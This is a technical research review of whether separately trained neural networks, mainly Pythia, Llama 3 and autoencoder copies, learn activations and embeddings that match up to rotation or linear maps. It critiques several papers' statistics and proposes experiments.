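Nelson and colleagues compared the full activation vectors of separately trained networks, so encoder noise did not affect their results. They gave both networks in a pair the same inputs and looked for the map that best turned one set of vectors into the other. They tried permutations of the axes (with sign flips), rigid maps (here with uniform scaling) and arbitrary linear maps. They measured error as the average distance between a mapped vector and its counterpart, divided by the largest distance between any two vectors.

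Nelson and colleagues tested two copies of Pythia-160M, two of ResNet-18, and two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. One pair of autoencoders is labeled MAE-timm and MAE-original. The other is labeled CheXpert-small and CheXpert-base, and its two models differ in size.

| Pair | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA | Efficiency of ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
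| Pythia-160M, two copies | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| MAE-timm and MAE-original | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| CheXpert-small and CheXpert-base | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18, two copies | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

Allowing a rotation cuts the error by 31% to 52%, so individual units correspond poorly between networks even where the vectors as a whole match fairly well.

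The quality of the match is harder to judge in absolute terms, because the errors are divided by the distance between the two inputs that are farthest apart. If the vectors are spread evenly in many dimensions, any two are about √2 times as far apart as each is from the average, and always guessing the average gives an error of about 0.71. Pythia's linear error of 0.131 would then mean an R² of about 0.97. But language models often have outliers. If one token's vector lies five times as far from the average as the others, always guessing the average gives an error of only about 0.20, and 0.131 would mean an R² of about 0.55.

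Comparisons within a row avoid this problem, but they don't fit the theory neatly. The linear identifiability theorem allows stretching between the last layers of two language models, whereas Nelson and colleagues predict a nearly rigid match for autoencoders. Moving from rigid to linear maps should therefore help Pythia more than the masked autoencoders, but it reduced Pythia's error by 13% and the masked autoencoders' errors by 67% and 54%. The masked autoencoders' rigid errors are about as low as Pythia's linear error, as Nelson and colleagues emphasise, but stretching evidently still matters a great deal for the masked autoencoders.

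Some of the advantage of linear maps may come from overfitting. Nelson and colleagues took the inputs from the networks' training data and do not describe a separate set for testing the maps. With Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions and 2,000 samples, for example, a regression would explain 38% of the variance even if the vectors were unrelated.

### What independent component analysis recovers

Finding the best rotation normally requires knowing which vector in one network corresponds to which in the other. ICA can recover part of this rotation from each network separately. It first rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, which turns any remaining linear difference between the networks into a rotation. It then rotates the axes to make the coordinates as independent as possible. If both networks have the same independent components, they end up with the same axes, apart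 from order and sign.

The efficiency in the table is the reduction in error from permutation to ICA, divided by the reduction from permutation to the best rigid map. For Pythia it was (0.219 − 0.202) / (0.219 − 0.150), or 25%, so ICA missed three quarters of the improvement available from fitting a rotation to matched samples. ICA also needs some supervision, because matching the order and signs of the axes requires comparing the two networks on the same inputs.

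Nelson and colleagues proved that small differences between two networks stay small after ICA, but their bound depends on how much better the best rotation is than nearby ones. If the data follow a normal distribution, all rotations are equally good and the bound becomes useless. The same is true of points spread evenly around a ring, because the ring looks the same after any rotation. ICA therefore can't orient an embedding like the rats' ring, which still requires matched samples.

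How well the axes correspond to real factors also varies. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders trained on images with known factors, such as an object's colour or position. A score for whether each axis represents only one factor rose from 0.34 to 0.79 on simple rendered shapes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a robot arm.

### Using one copy's autoencoder on another

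*Polymorphism Is Rotation* covers two cases. In one, the sparse autoencoder from one copy of Pythia-70m failed on the other copies until their activations were rotated. The other is a transformer with only 104,448 weights, trained from several seeds to check nested brackets of three kinds. In both cases the rotation came from orthogonal Procrustes analysis of matched activations. The first three rows of the table give the share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed, where a negative value is worse than guessing the average. The last two rows give the correlation between each autoencoder unit's response strengths to the same tokens in the two copies.

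| | Small transformer | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, other copy, unrotated | Negative at all internal sites | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Reconstruction, other copy, rotated | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, random noise with matched mean and covariance | 0.94 to 0.98 | – |
| Response correlation, unrotated | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Response correlation, rotated | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

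In the small transformer, the autoencoder reconstructed pure noise almost as well as it reconstructed the rotated activations of another copy. It has eight units for every dimension, so it can reproduce nearly any vector that varies in the same directions as its training data. The high scores after rotation therefore mainly show that the rotation lines up the directions in which the two copies vary most. The response correlations test more directly whether the copies contain the same features, and in Pythia-70m they stayed below 0.45 on average. The paper concludes that a non-rotational difference remains, but considers it secondary.

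*Polymorphism Is Rotation* also argues that the rotations between copies are indistinguishable from random ones. As part of its evidence, it reports that the distance between the fitted rotation R and the identity matrix I averaged 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for random rotations in 512 dimensions. But in d dimensions, ‖R − I‖² equals 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, so this match shows only that those entries average about zero. In directions where the activations hardly vary, noise determines the fitted rotation anyway.

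Autoencoders trained separately on each copy had decoder directions that matched across copies with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, without any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the copies' coordinates differing by a random rotation, because the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions should then have a cosine of only about 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders moved little during training. The match would then come from the shared encoder seed rather than the source models, which is a good reason to use a new encoder seed for every fit.

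Training also rotates the activations of a single copy. An autoencoder fitted to layer 3 of one Pythia-70m copy after 3,000 training steps scored −0.86 on the same copy after 143,000 steps. Rotation raised the score to 0.73. Fully trained copies with different seeds reached at least 0.85, so the fully trained copy may have been more similar to them than to its own earlier checkpoint. This comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints.

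The paper recommends rotating steering vectors before using them on another copy of the model, but its experiments applied them unrotated. In Pythia-70m, the unrotated vectors disturbed the other copies' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. This shows that unrotated vectors transfer poorly, but not that rotating them fixes the problem.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

Copies can have similar activations even if their components work differently. In the small transformer, the effects of removing each component from the first copy correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in the other copies, even after the weights had been aligned as closely as possible.

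Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 50 copies each of 24 small transformer designs with two, four or eight layers, and five copies each of two 12-layer designs. They focused on attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. A head's attention pattern is a table of these amounts. Rotating the residual stream does not change the table, so patterns from different copies can be compared directly.

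One study matched each attention head in a model to the most similar head in the same layer of every other separately trained copy. A head's stability score was the cosine similarity between its attention patterns and those of its matches on 100 prompts, averaged over the other copies. In an eight-layer model, this score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, heads in the middle layers were the least stable. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads in the deeper models more stable and left the models' predictions about equally accurate.

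Stability also fell as prompts became longer, but at least part of the decline comes from how the score is calculated. Even heads that behave very differently score as more similar on short prompts, because early tokens have few positions to attend to. For example, if one head spreads its attention evenly over the current and all earlier tokens and another attends only to the current token, their patterns have a cosine of 0.68 on five tokens and 0.30 on 50.

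Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the attention heads feeding into it. This makes sense because the stream contains the heads' sum. If two heads contribute a and b in one copy of the model, and each contributes half of a + b in another, the heads differ but their sum is the same.

However, Bali and colleagues scored the residual stream with CKA and the heads with the best-match cosine, and the two scales are not comparable. The two measures also have different chance levels, and CKA's depends on the number of prompts. With one 512-dimensional vector per prompt, two unrelated sets of evenly spread vectors have a linear CKA of about 0.84 for 100 prompts and 0.11 for 4,000. The nonlinear version of CKA that they used raises the same concern. Scoring the heads' outputs with CKA too, and shuffling the prompts to find the chance level, would make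 the comparison much more convincing. For now, it is a reasonable guess that embeddings of the residual stream will agree better across copies than embeddings of a single head's output.

### Other sizes and families

Models of different sizes have different numbers of dimensions, so their activations can't be compared coordinate by coordinate. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) instead compares distances and neighbours among token embeddings, the vectors a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. These are weights rather than compressed activations. The paper covers four sizes of GPT-2, five of Llama 3 and three of Gemma 2, and compares models only within a family because they split text into the same tokens.

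For each model, they computed the cosine between every pair of 20,000 tokens, then correlated these cosines across models. The correlations were high for most pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low for Gemma 2, which they don't explain. The larger Llama 3 models store an input vector for reading each token and a separate output vector for predicting it, and only the output vectors agreed across models. This fits the identifiability theorem, which constrains output vectors but not input vectors. The agreement is stronger than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem allows output vectors to differ by a linear map, which can change the cosines.

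Lee and colleagues also compared local structure by writing each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. Rotating, shifting or rescaling all the vectors leaves these weights unchanged. Most tokens had very similar weights across models of the same family.

They then used this similarity to transfer steering vectors. They fitted a linear map between two models' output vectors on 100,000 tokens, applied it to a steering vector from the smaller model, and added the result to the larger model's activations. They report that vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 could steer the 8B version on behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the map was tested on activations that were not used to fit it. By contrast, Zhang and Xin's transfer between two Pythia models failed, but they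 replaced whole activations. Adding a vector is less demanding because it leaves the rest of the activation in place.

In theory, Lee and colleagues used the wrong map. If a matrix A relates two models' last-layer activations, the inverse transpose of A relates their output vectors. The two matrices are guaranteed to give a steering vector the same direction only if A is a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling. The successful transfer suggests that A is close to a rotation in the directions that matter for steering, or that steering still works when the direction is fairly inaccurate.

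According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Alan Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps (a linear map plus a shift) between the residual stream activations of differently sized models in 2025. They used these maps to transfer a sparse autoencoder from the smaller model to the larger one, where training from the transferred autoencoder took less compute than training from scratch.

Comparing models from different families is harder because they split text differently. One model may treat "unhappiness" as a single token and another as three, so there are no matched tokens to regress on. Researchers can instead compare embeddings of each word's last token, or of whole texts, as in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. A base model and its fine-tuned version share a tokenizer but are not separately trained. In Llama 3, their token embeddings had correlations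 close to 1, which mostly shows that fine-tuning changed them little.

### How much shared training data could explain

Lee and colleagues did not know what data the models had been trained on and assumed that it overlapped heavily within each family. Their results can't separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared tokenizer or similar architecture. The Pythia-70m copies were all trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Bali and colleagues used two collections, but only the 12-layer models were trained on the second, so the models trained on different data also differed in depth.

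The agreement between models seems to depend heavily on the training data. A few tokens had completely different neighbour weights across models. Lee and colleagues suspect that these are tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which are in the vocabulary but hardly occur in the training text, so their vectors may still be close to their random starting values. If so, the architecture and tokenizer alone do not produce the agreement.

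Shared training data are a problem if the claim is that the embedding reflects language in general and not one collection of text, but not if the question is only whether retraining gives the same embedding. One test that needs fairly little compute is to split a collection in half and train small models from several seeds on each half. If R² is 0.80 between models trained on the same half and 0.78 between models trained on different halves (these numbers are also invented), the choice of documents hardly affects the embedding. Both halves would still have the same mix of sources, so a stricter test would use two collections from different sources.

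Repeated tokens in the test text can also make unrelated models appear to agree. In the earliest layers, a vector depends mostly on the current token, so each repetition of a token contributes nearly the same vector. Suppose that two models assign unrelated random vectors of 512 numbers to the 2,000 distinct tokens in a text of 10,000 tokens. If the tokens are equally common, the R² expected by chance is 512/1,999, or 0.26, instead of the 0.05 that the length of the text suggests. New text that contains the same tokens does not fix this, so the map has to be tested on tokens that were not used to fit it. With three-dimensional embeddings, the chance level is 0.0015, provided the encoders did not learn from shared labels.

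### From full activations to low-dimensional embeddings

None of these experiments fitted a low-dimensional encoder to several separately trained language models and scored the agreement. Nelson and colleagues compared full activation vectors, and Lee and colleagues compared weights. Bali and colleagues placed heads from many copies in a single two-dimensional t-SNE map, and the heads clustered by relative depth. But each point in the map is a head, and a single joint map provides no separate embeddings to compare. The closest measurement is probably the disagreement that Nielsen and colleagues found between image networks with two-dimensional last layers. Those two dimensions were part of the networks, so a separate encoder could not have caused the disagreement.

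If the activations of two copies differed only by a rotation, PCA would give them the same embedding apart from flipped signs, as long as the leading axes had clearly different variances. Real copies also differ in other ways, and their embeddings can differ greatly even when their full activations agree closely. Suppose a rotation explains 90% of the variance between copies, and a contrastive encoder relies on directions that hold 5% of the variance. Those directions could fall entirely within the unexplained 10% or entirely outside it, so the embeddings could agree perfectly or not at all.

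The rotation also provides another way to remove encoder noise. A researcher can fit the encoder to one copy, rotate a second copy's activations to match the first, and apply the same encoder to both. The R² between the two embeddings, measured on text not used to fit the rotation, then depends on the copies and the rotation but not on a second encoder fit. Random noise can pass the reconstruction test but would fail this one, because each token's embeddings in the two copies have to be close. The result still favours whatever the encoder learned from the first copy, so this test can supplement separate fits but not replace them.

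The nine public copies of Pythia-70m are enough to try both approaches. Fitting five encoders to each copy would give 45 embeddings, with 90 pairs from the same copy and 900 from different copies.
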